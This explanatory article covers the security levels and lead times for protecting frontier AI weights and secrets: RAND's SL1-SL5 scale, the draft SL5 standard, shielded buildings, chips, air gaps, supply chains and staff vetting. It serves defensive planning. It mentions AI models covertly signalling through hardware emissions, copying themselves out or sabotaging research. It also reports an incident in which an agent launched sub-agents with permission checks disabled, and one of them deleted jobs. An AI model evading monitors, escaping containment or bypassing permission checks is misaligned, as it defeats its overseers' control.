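# How long secure AI infrastructure takes to build, and whether short AGI timelines leave time for it

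## What is being protected, and from whom?

Secure AI infrastructure means the buildings, chips, networks and vetted staff that protect an advanced AI model from people who would copy it, tamper with it or shut it down. The most capable models may come to matter to national security, and the intelligence services of the strongest states would then try to get at them. Defending against those services takes facilities and hardware that nobody can order on short notice, but many forecasters expect AI that would justify the effort within a few years. Whether the work can finish in time depends partly on what a company has to protect and how strong an attacker it is defending against.

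### Weights and secrets

The obvious target for theft is a model's weights. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and software agents, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model does its tasks well, so they hold its abilities. Anyone who copies the files containing the weights and has suitable computers can run the model.

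Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, supplied the vocabulary for most later work on the subject. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and gave the cost of running a finished model as under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate, GPT-4's training budget would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These 2024 figures leave a lot out. Sella Nevo, who led the study, said in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that a thief avoids spending at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably much more counting talent and infrastructure.

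The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. A frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models of its time) normally keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets customers send requests over the internet. It can monitor those requests, block one that asks for help with a weapon, and close accounts. The lab has none of these controls over a copy running on someone else's machines, and it can't recall the copy. Whoever has the copy can also retrain it to remove the refusals the lab taught it. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

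The size of model weights helps the defender. Frontier models take up terabytes, so a thief has to move a lot of data past any monitoring. If a lab capped its outgoing connection at one megabit per second, transferring a single terabyte would take about three months.

Algorithmic secrets have no such protection. These are the unpublished methods and design knowledge that a lab uses to build its models, and they are worth a lot. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. Some of the most valuable methods are simple enough to explain in a short conversation. Experts at the RAND workshop behind the study thought that the central idea of the transformer,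 the design underlying modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A lab can confine weights to a few servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that anyone can isolate them completely.

Stolen weights give the thief one working model at once, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. In an example from the same study, someone who had learned early how to train models on human ratings of their answers would have kept that advantage in each later generation of models.

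Neither asset keeps its value forever. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes how the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall after a lab first demonstrates it, as hardware and methods improve. Security therefore mostly delays others from gaining the capability. It is hard to say in general how long the delay lasts, because some methods give a lab an edge for a few weeks and others for years.

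### Five attackers, five levels

"Secure" means little without specifying the attacker. RAND researchers tried to specify the threats in a 2024 study, for which they interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials, industry security specialists and 14 senior staff members of frontier AI companies. They listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to a model's weights, in nine categories. Some are mundane, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password or exploiting software that missed an update. Others involve bribery, tampering with equipment, reading the stray signals that electronics give off or, in the extreme case, a military takeover. The researchers included a vector only if they found a real attack that had used it or if enough of the experts vouched for it.

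The experts then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector was for each of five classes of attacker. Feasibility can vary widely between classes. In its press release for the study, RAND (2024) estimated that an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state might have more than an 80 percent chance. Eight of the 38 vectors appeared feasible only for states, so a company can have good commercial security and still have no defence against them.

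The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes of attacker. A protective measure generally belongs to the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly carry out the attack it blocks, and each level includes everything below it. The table gives RAND's estimate of each attacker's resources for a single operation and one example of an attack that the level should stop.

| Level | Attacker's people, time and budget | An attack the level should stop |
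|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with some security expertise; several days; up to $1,000 | A hobbyist scans thousands of companies for unpatched machines |
| SL2 | One capable professional; several weeks; up to $10,000 | A lone hacker sends staff a fake login page to harvest passwords |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals; several months; up to $1 million. Also insiders | A disgruntled researcher tries to walk out with a copy of the weights |
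| SL4 | About 100 people in several trades; a year; up to $10 million, with state support | A foreign intelligence service breaks in through software flaws that the makers do not know about |
| SL5 | About 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge; years; up to $1 billion, with state support | A state plants staff, doctors hardware before delivery and hacks the network, all in one campaign |

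An SL5 attacker is much stronger than an SL4 attacker, with a hundred times the budget (a billion dollars) and, if "years" means three, 3,000 person-years of labour rather than about 100. The budget also excludes much of what a leading state already owns. Such a state has spent decades building up listening posts, agents and stocks of unknown software flaws (zero-days), which it can reuse from one target to the next. An attacker with fifty zero-days will get through defences that would stop an attacker with two, so RAND asks for more independent layers of security at each level: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

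RAND reserves the SL5 class for the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. Precedent suggests that stealing an AI model might be one of them. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives the example of the F-35 fighter. Its intellectual property alone cost the United States more than $50 billion, and China stole many of its designs. It would not be absurd for a state to spend a billion dollars stealing something that valuable.

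RAND's evidence is also weakest at the top of the scale. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on fundamentals about SL4 and SL5. Some thought that the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's wording reflects this disagreement. It says that systems at the lower levels can "likely" thwart their attackers, or most of them, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the operations it faces. Even a finished SL5 facility would therefore be likely, but not guaranteed, to thwart most of those operations.

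Algorithmic secrets have a parallel scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same five attackers, increased the number of attack vectors to 44, and wrote a separate set of measures for each level. A lab may reasonably be at different levels on the two scales, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its algorithmic secrets. Unless otherwise noted, SL1 to SL5 here refer to weights.

### Theft, sabotage and denial of use

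RAND's 2024 levels measure only protection against copying, but an attacker may instead want to sabotage a model or deny its owner the use of it. Sabotage means corrupting the model or the research behind it, for example by adding poisoned text to the training data so that a secret trigger makes the model misbehave. Nevo points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company has weak commercial reasons to worry about this, because a backdoor that a foreign state plants for use in wartime does not reduce the company's peacetime profits. Denial of use means stopping the owner from running the model, whether by destroying chips, cutting power or deleting files. A state that cannot catch up with a rival may try to slow the rival down instead.

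*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, is the most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into building and engineering requirements. It aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a lab's critical assets, which means guarding against theft, sabotage and denial of access, respectively. It also counts the AI models themselves among the possible insiders, since a model with aims of its own might try to copy itself out of the lab or sabotage research, but it does not yet include measures specific to that threat.

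How long the work takes depends on what the site must be protected against. A site could be secure against theft well before it is secure against sabotage, because thieves have to get terabytes of data out, which a narrow enough connection will prevent, while saboteurs only have to get something small in. Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data screened for hidden attacks, but they concede that reliable detection is an unsolved research problem, so nobody can say when it will be ready. Measures against theft can also make denial of use worse. Under RAND's SL5 benchmark, staff may not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix a critical fault, which helps secrecy but reduces uptime.

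### The need date and the ready date

Lead time is the time between deciding to obtain something and having it in working order. For a shielded building, it includes design, permits, construction and inspection. The ready date is when a given security level is in place and tested. The need date is when a model that ought to have that level of protection first exists. The question is whether the ready date comes before the need date.

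Security arrives in time if the decision date plus the lead time for the whole level is no later than the need date. If the lead time were four years and the need date January 2031, a lab that committed after January 2027 would be late by the length of its delay, unless it shortened the work.

The need date depends on when a model exists, not when it is released, because a thief can take the weights from the training cluster before any customer has seen the model. The methods behind a model exist before the model does, so their need date is earlier. Security that arrives six months after the need date protects later models but does nothing about a copy stolen in the meantime.

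Deciding when the security will be needed requires a judgement about which models deserve which protection, which RAND deliberately left to others. The main case Thiergart and colleagues give for SL5 is a lab approaching fully automated AI research, where AI does the work of building better AI. At that point the model is worth more to its owner for doing research than as a product, and it is worth more to a rival state too.

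The answer also depends on the security level, because both the date a level is needed and the date labs can reach it vary. A model that could help a criminal gang may call for SL3 long before any model calls for SL5, and the lower levels take less time to reach. RAND thought in 2024 that labs could centralise their copies of the weights and cut the number of people with access within a year, while some SL5 measures might take several years. A lab could therefore be years late for SL5 even if it reached SL3 well before it was needed. *Closing the AI Security Gap* places frontier companies at roughly SL3 in 2026. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the web page of the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard, labs on the default path will probably reach automated AI research before they reach SL5. That forecast does not settle whether they will reach SL4 first.

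## Which parts of a secure AI data centre take years to build?

SL5 is slow to reach mainly because some parts of it must be decided before construction or chip manufacturing begins. Thiergart and colleagues limited the first draft of their SL5 standard (version 0.1, March 2026) to these parts, which cover buildings, chips, networks, supply chains and staff vetting. They deferred the many ordinary controls that a lab can adopt later. The draft is an overlay, meaning a set of additions to the catalogue of security controls kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

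The draft SL5 overlay asserts that labs cannot retrofit these capabilities on short notice but gives no construction times, so it is a better guide to which parts are slow than to how slow they are. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, found no established standards specific to AI data centre security (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), so there is no official standard to check the overlay against. The NIST draft also left buildings, supply chains and staff to other work. The overlay has at least reached NIST, whose agenda for a July 2026 workshop lists a talk on it next to one on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). For now, the case that a requirement takes years has to be based on what meeting it involves, and on that basis some requirements look much slower than others.

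### Buildings

US intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive material in rooms built to a standard called ICD 705. In Thiergart and colleagues' adaptation for AI, any computer with a network path to the protected models or secrets must be in a "Red Zone" that meets the standard. This applies to researchers' desks as well as the data hall, so a lab whose staff work in San Francisco would need a Red Zone there too.

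The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form one continuous barrier. It has no windows unless a safety code requires them, and every pipe, air duct and power cable has to cross it without leaving a gap. People enter through mantraps, small vestibules with two interlocking doors that stop anyone from following an authorised person in. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material sits outside locked containers, as it probably does in a hall full of running servers. The guards therefore have to be on or near the site, which affects where a lab can build.

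The barrier also has to stop radio waves. A working computer gives off faint electromagnetic signals, and its power draw varies with what it is doing, so an attacker with a nearby antenna or a tap on the power line may be able to reconstruct some of the data. The countermeasures are called TEMPEST, and in a Red Zone they include radio shielding around the room, dedicated equipment to smooth the power supply, and a ban on wireless devices.

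The computers with direct access to the weights run in a weight enclave, the innermost part of the protected network, and their racks need additional shielded enclosures of their own. These enclosures must attenuate signals by 100 decibels from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, so that only one ten-billionth of a signal's power gets out. Besides the ordinary reason for this extra layer, Thiergart and colleagues give an unusual one, which is that an advanced model might vary its own hardware's emissions to send messages past the people guarding it.

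At 10 gigahertz the wavelength is 3 centimetres, so a slit only a centimetre long would ruin shielding this strong. Doors need conductive seals, and pipes and cables need special fittings or filters where they pass through the shielding. Builders can plan for all this at the design stage, so the draft tells labs to engineer the countermeasures into construction as far as practicable.

Adding shielding to a finished data hall would be closer to rebuilding it than upgrading it. The hall has large openings for cooling and thick bundles of cable, so a contractor would have to expose the whole perimeter, close it, line it with shielding and then reroute the power and cooling through proper fittings. The cluster probably couldn't keep running during this work. The lab would have to move the machines out or leave them idle, and idle accelerators lose value quickly. If the hall already held protected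 models, vetted staff would also have to escort every builder. Shielded racks wouldn't fully solve the problem, because they have to fit the floor, the power feeds and the liquid cooling, and they don't provide the mantraps or the continuous walls.

Builders also have to dig trenches for hardened, alarmed conduit. Traffic from a weight enclave must run through this conduit when it leaves the Red Zone, even if the traffic is encrypted. Ordinary classified facilities need such conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

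How much of this a lab needs depends on the threat. Thiergart and colleagues apply a smaller set of ICD 705 requirements to theft of weights and a larger set to sabotage and theft of algorithmic secrets. Soundproofing, for instance, does little to protect terabytes of weights but a lot to protect a method that a researcher can explain aloud. They also leave several specifications open, including whether racks need the full 100 decibels and whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building. These details affect the schedule because an architect can't finish a design without them. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether a company's own security chief can meaningfully certify a site, as the draft currently allows. If not, the lab will also have to wait for a government inspector.

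### Chips

An AI accelerator, a chip built to train and run AI models, sits in a server next to an ordinary processor called the host. The host loads the data and issues the commands. In a normal server, anyone who controls the host can usually read the accelerator's memory, which holds the model's weights. Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators that keep the weights safe even when attackers control the host completely.

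This takes several pieces of hardware working in sequence:

1. The manufacturer burns a secret key into each chip, which gives the chip an identity that nobody can forge.
2. When the chip starts up, it accepts only firmware (its built-in control software) that the manufacturer has signed, and it keeps a record of what it loaded.
3. The chip signs that record and sends it to a remote checker, a step called attestation. The checker can then confirm that it is dealing with a genuine chip running approved firmware.
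4. The weights arrive encrypted. The chip shuts the host out of the relevant memory before decrypting them, and it encrypts anything that goes back out, including data bound for other accelerators.
5. If somebody opens or probes the chip, it detects the tampering and may erase its secrets.

Some of this is already sold as confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which a key server releases the key to a model only after the hardware has passed attestation. The design does not protect against flaws in the application, and customers must secure their own network connections and storage.

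Hardware security features can't be added later through a software update. The identity key has to be installed during manufacture. The circuits that encrypt links or block memory access take up space on the chip, so designers must include them before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. A lab can require these features in its purchase contracts, but it has to ask for them while the vendor is still designing the chip's architecture.

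The one real case for estimating this is NVIDIA's work on confidential computing for its graphics processors (GPUs, the most common kind of accelerator). According to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post by elsiejang1 from early 2026, NVIDIA began the research around 2019, after a single customer asked for the technology. The first chip to support it, the H100, offered the feature in July 2023, about four years later, and general availability followed in 2024. A motivated vendor can probably move faster, since NVIDIA's engineers requested the necessary circuits late in the H100's hardware development and still got them in. But if four years is typical, a feature that nobody had started on by early 2026 would arrive around 2030, after the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

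A request that misses a chip's design window has to wait at least one generation. NVIDIA releases a new generation every year, according to Signal Integrity Journal. Each takes more than a year to develop, so the design of next year's chip is already well advanced, and a request made today may have to wait for a later one.

The largest security gap in current chips is their dependence on the host processor. Thiergart and colleagues point out that on Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation announced in 2024, both memory isolation and code verification rely on the host's security features. According to the company white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the host must be an Intel or AMD processor that can isolate a virtual machine, a self-contained computer simulated in software. The GPU's driver runs inside that virtual machine and sets up a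 secret key with the GPU, so the two can exchange encrypted data through memory that anyone on the server can read. This works well against a prying cloud operator, but an attacker who breaks the host processor's protection also gets the driver's key.

Encryption between accelerators has improved faster. On Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, a protected group of eight GPUs exchanges data unencrypted, because NVIDIA removed the encryption to improve performance. Blackwell encrypts those links for up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA advertises Rubin, the next generation, as the first to offer a protected environment spanning a whole rack of 72 GPUs, and now lists the rack as in full production. But large training runs use many racks, and the SL5 requirement covers every link between accelerators in the enclave, including those between racks.

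Rubin may not solve the host problem either, because its accelerators still appear to rely on the host. At a briefing covered in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, Nvidia attributed the rack-wide protection to the confidential computing feature in its new host processor, Vera. Buyers would need to trust only one vendor for both chips, which is some improvement.

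Physical attack is another weak spot. Nertney and Mandakolathur count "basic" physical attacks as in scope for commercial designs, such as a device clipped onto the connection between host and GPU to record the traffic, but exclude "sophisticated" ones. Thiergart and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they say that commercial designs exclude physical attack. But a lab at SL5 has to expect sophisticated attacks, so covering the basic ones doesn't help it much. The H100 guards its GPU memory with access rules but doesn't encrypt it, elsiejang1 notes, so someone who got past those rules could read it.

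No commercial chip addresses what Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack, in which a compromised host runs approved programs on the accelerator, each harmless by itself, in an order that might copy the weights out piece by piece. They see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the chip's firmware checks that tasks run in an approved order. A lab could also merge many small operations into a few large programs and verify that those leak nothing. This second approach needs no help from the chip vendor, so it might be ready sooner, but it could make the software much harder to write. Thiergart and colleagues list whether either approach will work for real training runs as an open question.

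Labs will also find it hard to check a vendor's claims. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece the design together from scattered and incomplete disclosures. Only one component was open source, and the work produced security findings to report to NVIDIA.

Speed is probably no longer the main obstacle, at least for running models, because NVIDIA measured only a minimal slowdown for confidential inference on Blackwell. A bigger difficulty is that labs also use other companies' chips. Anthropic, for example, also trains and runs its models on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and as of early 2026 elsiejang1 could find no comparable on-chip protection in either. Such a lab would have to confine its most sensitive models to NVIDIA's hardware or wait for the other vendors to develop similar protection, which NVIDIA began doing around 2019.

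### Networks

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside world. The SL5 draft requires an air gap around everything a lab uses to develop, train and internally run its protected models. The protected network can cover several sites, but traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data.

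Inside this network, the weight enclaves hold the machines that train, run or study the protected models. These machines run only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed, and nobody may program on them interactively. Ordinary experiments, including those that an AI model designs and writes, run outside the enclaves on machines that have no access to the weights.

Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how much data can leave per second. Unlike most defences, this bandwidth cap doesn't depend on detecting the attacker, so it holds even if every alarm fails.

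The draft sets no figure for the cap, so the table uses a hypothetical model whose weights fill 10 terabytes. It shows how long the weights would take to transfer out at different speeds, and how much text the same link could carry if each token takes about four bytes.

| Outbound limit | Time for 10 terabytes to leave | Text the link can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 2.2 hours | About 310 million tokens a second |
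| 100 megabits a second | 9 days | About 3 million tokens a second |
| 1 megabyte a second | 116 days | 250,000 tokens a second |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years | 25,000 tokens a second |

A thief could copy the weights overnight at 10 gigabits a second. With a cap of 1 megabyte a second, the theft would take 116 days, even if the thief used the entire link and nobody noticed that legitimate traffic had stopped. A thief who could hide in only 1 percent of the traffic would need almost 32 years. But compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut the 116 days to 29, so the cap needs a safety margin. The proposal also includes monitoring and running totals of how much data has left.

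The limit also restricts the lab. If each AI agent writes 100 tokens a second, 2,500 agents would fill a link that carries a quarter of a million tokens a second, and a lab that wanted to automate its research might run far more. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, combining results, or sending out only a high-level plan for less capable models to carry out. The whole approach depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs, as they acknowledge, and it does not protect algorithmic secrets.

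Guo and Tomlinson also mention rate-limited gateways as an option for some high-security data centres, so the idea has support beyond the SL5 group. The rate limit causes the most difficulty for training. Labs have begun to spread training over several data centres because one site may not have enough power or cooling. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which links distant sites with dedicated fibre so they can train a model together in near real time. The machines must keep exchanging adjustments to the model's weights, and without compression, each full set of adjustments is about as large as the model. At 1 megabyte a second, a single exchange for the 10-terabyte model would take 116 days, while conventional training needs one every few seconds.

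The draft requires each weight enclave to fit in one facility and forbids direct network links between enclaves. Any transfer above the cap has to travel on encrypted disks. A van can carry plenty of data on disks (10 terabytes a day averages 116 megabytes a second), but the delay is a problem. The draft suggests that training might synchronise once a day by courier, but calls this speculative. It also leaves open whether anyone can secure long-distance connections against the strongest states, even with several encryption devices in series. The rule might be loosened if that proves possible, but otherwise distributed training of protected models may be infeasible.

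The network equipment itself doesn't look slow to obtain. Staff can unplug a cable in a minute, and devices that limit data rates are not exotic. The years come from the buildings. A lab that can't divide its training between sites needs one site with enough power for the whole run, and it has to choose that site long before construction starts. It also has to decide which machines belong in the enclave before it can lay out the shielded rooms. (Getting staff to work productively behind the air gap is slow as well, but for different reasons.)

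### Supply chains

All the chip protections assume that the factory made the chip as designed. An attacker who alters it during manufacture can add a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. Attackers can also tamper with network cards, power supplies and the small management chips that let technicians control servers remotely, though this gives them less access.

Inspection is the most direct defence. Under the draft, a lab tests a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host cannot read the protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. It also checks critical parts with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, and repeats the inspections periodically. These methods can catch counterfeits and crude additions, but a skilled change among the billions of transistors on a modern accelerator would be much harder to find. Testing a sample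 also cannot guarantee that the other chips are sound.

So the lab also has to know who made each product it uses. It ranks its suppliers by how critical their products are, buys from qualified manufacturers, and writes security requirements into contracts that also bind the suppliers' subcontractors. Its due diligence extends to fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. The engineers who develop critical components are vetted too.

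A lab can do some of this for hardware it already owns, since it can X-ray an old server as easily as a new one. But it can't retroactively supervise the factory or reconstruct who handled the parts on the way. New contract terms apply to future orders, and a supplier with customers waiting has little reason to accept intrusive ones. Guo and Tomlinson describe the supply chain for AI hardware as concentrated and poorly secured, and say intense demand has compressed the development cycle.

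The supply chain controls are the least specific part of the SL5 draft. For most of them, it refers the reader to existing NIST guidance and adds a sentence or two of emphasis. It recommends having several suppliers for critical components where feasible, but its requirements for accelerators currently favour a single company. It only partly addresses this conflict, advising compensating protections in such markets without saying what would be sufficient.

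Having a government bring production home would probably take too long for a lab in a hurry, and the draft doesn't ask for it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures NVIDIA's accelerators, announced a plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. That took more than four years, even though TSMC already knew how to make the chips. An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korea, advanced packaging to join the memory to the processor, and boards and power equipment from many other places. Moving only the chip plant would leave attackers with all the other points of entry. Because a foreign state can recruit an employee in Arizona too, a domestic factory would still need vetted workers and inspections.

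The US government's smaller Trusted Foundry programme accredits manufacturers to make sensitive chips. Thiergart and colleagues think it could be useful for some components. But private companies can use it only if they are working on a government contract, so for most labs, access depends on a political decision as well as on manufacturing capacity.

### Requirements without a known solution

Money and early planning would deal with most of the construction and much of the chip work. But according to the draft, the answers to three of its open questions could change the architecture or the policy behind it. Two of these are whether long-distance links can be made safe enough and whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

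The third is screening outside data for hidden attacks, which still lacks a reliable method. Under the draft, incoming text, code and images have to wait in a physically separate staging area until automated screening clears them, and people review what the screening flags. A lab can build the staging area on a normal construction schedule, but it can't predict how long the research needed for the detectors will take.

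The paper recommends that labs record which version of a detector screened each batch of data, so that they can rescan it when better tools arrive. That helps with data still in storage. If a model has already trained on a poisoned batch, a later scan can reveal the problem, but the lab may have to retrain the model.

Another question, from an appendix, is whether accelerators that meet the SL5 hardware requirements will be available when labs need them. A lab could finish its shielded halls on schedule and still have no suitable chips.

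## How fast can a company change its software, staff and working habits?

A lab can change its access rules and software settings much faster than its buildings or chips. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposes 262 controls for reaching SL3, the level meant to stop organised criminals and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from the same NIST catalogue that the SL5 draft builds on, so a lab that adopts them shouldn't have to start again if it later aims for a higher level.

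RAND designed the plan so that a lab could introduce the controls in steps over six to 12 months. A lab that began on the day of publication would finish between February and August 2027. This estimate assumes a willing company, and labs' record so far suggests they move more slowly.

### Software and access rules

One of the simplest measures is to keep fewer copies of the weights, since each copy adds a target and a machine to monitor. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops. Deleting those copies is quick, but the lab also has to move the work that relied on them.

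Labs can also give fewer people access to the weights. A thief needs to take over only one account that can read them, and a lab can watch each account more closely and ask its holder about anything odd if there are, say, 20 rather than 500. RAND's 2024 list of steps that labs could complete within a year also included hiring outsiders to attack the lab's systems and setting up a programme to catch malicious insiders. None of the steps was in wide use at the time.

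Anthropic's published controls show what else a lab can do without new buildings or chips. In May 2025 the company adopted ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a standard from its own safety policy, with security measures aimed at thieves other than states. Anthropic said these included limits on outgoing data, control over the software on staff computers, and a requirement for two people to authorise sensitive actions. According to a security blogger's summary (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), the company's August 2026 risk report lists ten controls. Staff log in with hardware security keys, which defeat fake login pages because they respond only to the genuine site. People with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, so a stolen session soon expires. The cloud systems also reject privileged commands from unapproved locations.

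Such controls protect only the people and machines they cover. The August report describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many jobs. None of the agents were monitored. Anthropic found out because of the deletions, and without records it can't confirm its belief that the agent made an honest mistake. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all work on sensitive clusters. Finding leftovers like those old instructions takes longer than changing a setting because nobody has a list of them.

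### Vetting and supervising staff

Staff are a harder problem than software. A foreign state can bribe or threaten an employee who has legitimate access, so a lab has to decide whom to trust and then limit what any one person can do. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access it gives to protected models and critical infrastructure. (These are separate from the SL scale, which rates the whole organisation.)

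| Sensitivity level | Main checks and obligations, each level adding to the last |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A background disclosure form, a standard non-disclosure agreement, periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees, and notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring of work on protected systems, and restrictions after leaving the company |

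The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long questionnaire that applicants for US security clearances fill in. The company can check the answers only against sources a private business may lawfully use. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

Two-person rules reduce the damage if vetting fails. Under these rules, two people must approve any sensitive operation on a protected model, and at least one of them must be at SenL-5. A lab can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person's part works alone. A foreign intelligence service then has to recruit two employees instead of one.

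In the Red Zones, the shielded areas that hold the protected network, anyone who isn't SenL-5 staff needs a continuous SenL-5 escort. Two authorised people must also be present at all times, so keeping one room open around the clock takes at least nine full-time SenL-5 employees, before allowing for holidays or illness.

This could make the vetting programme much larger than it seems. Researchers who use the protected network must also work in a Red Zone. Taken literally, the March 2026 draft requires each of them to have either SenL-5 vetting or a constant escort, even though it describes SenL-5 as the level for custodians of the weights. A lab with 500 such researchers would have to put most of them through the most demanding checks or redesign how they work.

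Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest approximation of government clearances that a private company can feasibly run, but they doubt that it is enough for SL5. A company can ask applicants about their foreign contacts, but it can't check the answers against intelligence files, so a trained agent with a clean record might well pass. They suggest that labs may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers.

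State law hinders even ordinary background checks. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that in California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, an employer that commissions an investigative report on a person must tell them about it, get their written permission and offer them a copy. An expert on economic espionage told the US Senate that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company doesn't want to give a suspected agent its counterintelligence assessment.

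### Why government methods fit the labs badly

A researcher improving a commercial model usually can't get a government clearance instead, because they have neither a government agency as sponsor nor official duties that require classified information. According to RAND, an applicant needs both. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart objected that the process is too slow for the AI industry, where a lab might otherwise put a new hire to work within weeks.

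Nationality is a bigger obstacle, because the United States rarely grants clearances to non-citizens. Thiergart said that labs employ an extremely high proportion of foreign technical staff, perhaps including some in critical positions whom they couldn't replace. No figures for individual companies are public, but Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That estimate includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so it overstates how many would be ineligible. Even so, most labs would lose a large part of their research staff under a citizens-only rule.

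On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person to use two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, including for its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The order applied to use of the models and was not a vetting scheme, but it showed how abruptly a rule based on nationality can take staff off their work.

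Just Security favors judging people by their contacts and conduct, with deeper checks for those who can do more harm. Most employees would need only basic screening, while the few who can move model weights would be vetted continuously. A presidential memorandum from early June 2026 directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their models, including by vetting personnel. The government could keep the sensitive findings and send the lab only a recommendation, which might ease the problem with California law. How quickly this could work depends on how many investigators the agencies provide, which the memorandum doesn't specify.

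The other standard government method is strict compartments, in which each employee learns only what a particular task requires, so a spy in one team can't steal another team's work. Thiergart thinks the extreme form common in US government programmes would reduce the labs' productivity too much. An engineer trying to find out why a training run failed may need to know about the data, the model's design and the hardware, and strict compartments could keep the engineer from seeing the cause. Thiergart also doubts that labs could persuade their best engineers to move to a secure site in the desert.

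### Secrets that staff carry in their heads

Research staff work with algorithmic secrets every day, so protecting those secrets restricts ordinary work far more than protecting the weights does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have a separate five-level scale for algorithmic secrets. Its central principle is compartments, which get stricter at each level from 2 to 5. A lab also has to protect the weights to a suitable level, because anyone who has them may be able to work out some of the secrets.

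The first two levels are mostly good industry practice, which many labs may already follow. Level 3 adds formal rules for classifying data, a programme against insider threats, separated networks and checks on suppliers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a lab can probably do this within a recognisable corporate structure. Levels 4 and 5 would reshape the organisation. Researchers might work in isolated, shielded compartments, with government-standard vetting and restrictions on their travel and communication. Labs might be unable to do some of this without government help.

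Technical controls address only part of the problem. The experts in the study rated human spying and exploiting weaknesses in a lab's staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs. An employee may also accidentally give away a method in a conference talk or a casual conversation.

A theft at Google shows how little equipment a deliberate insider needs. Thiergart cites it as a warning because many people regard Google as a leader in security. Software engineer Linwei Ding took more than 500 confidential files on the company's AI chips and data centres. According to US prosecutors, Ding spent about a year pasting material into a note-taking app on a company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. A bandwidth cap designed to stop someone copying out terabytes of model weights would have let these files through. In January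 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The verdict may deter others, but it came more than two and a half years after the copying ended.

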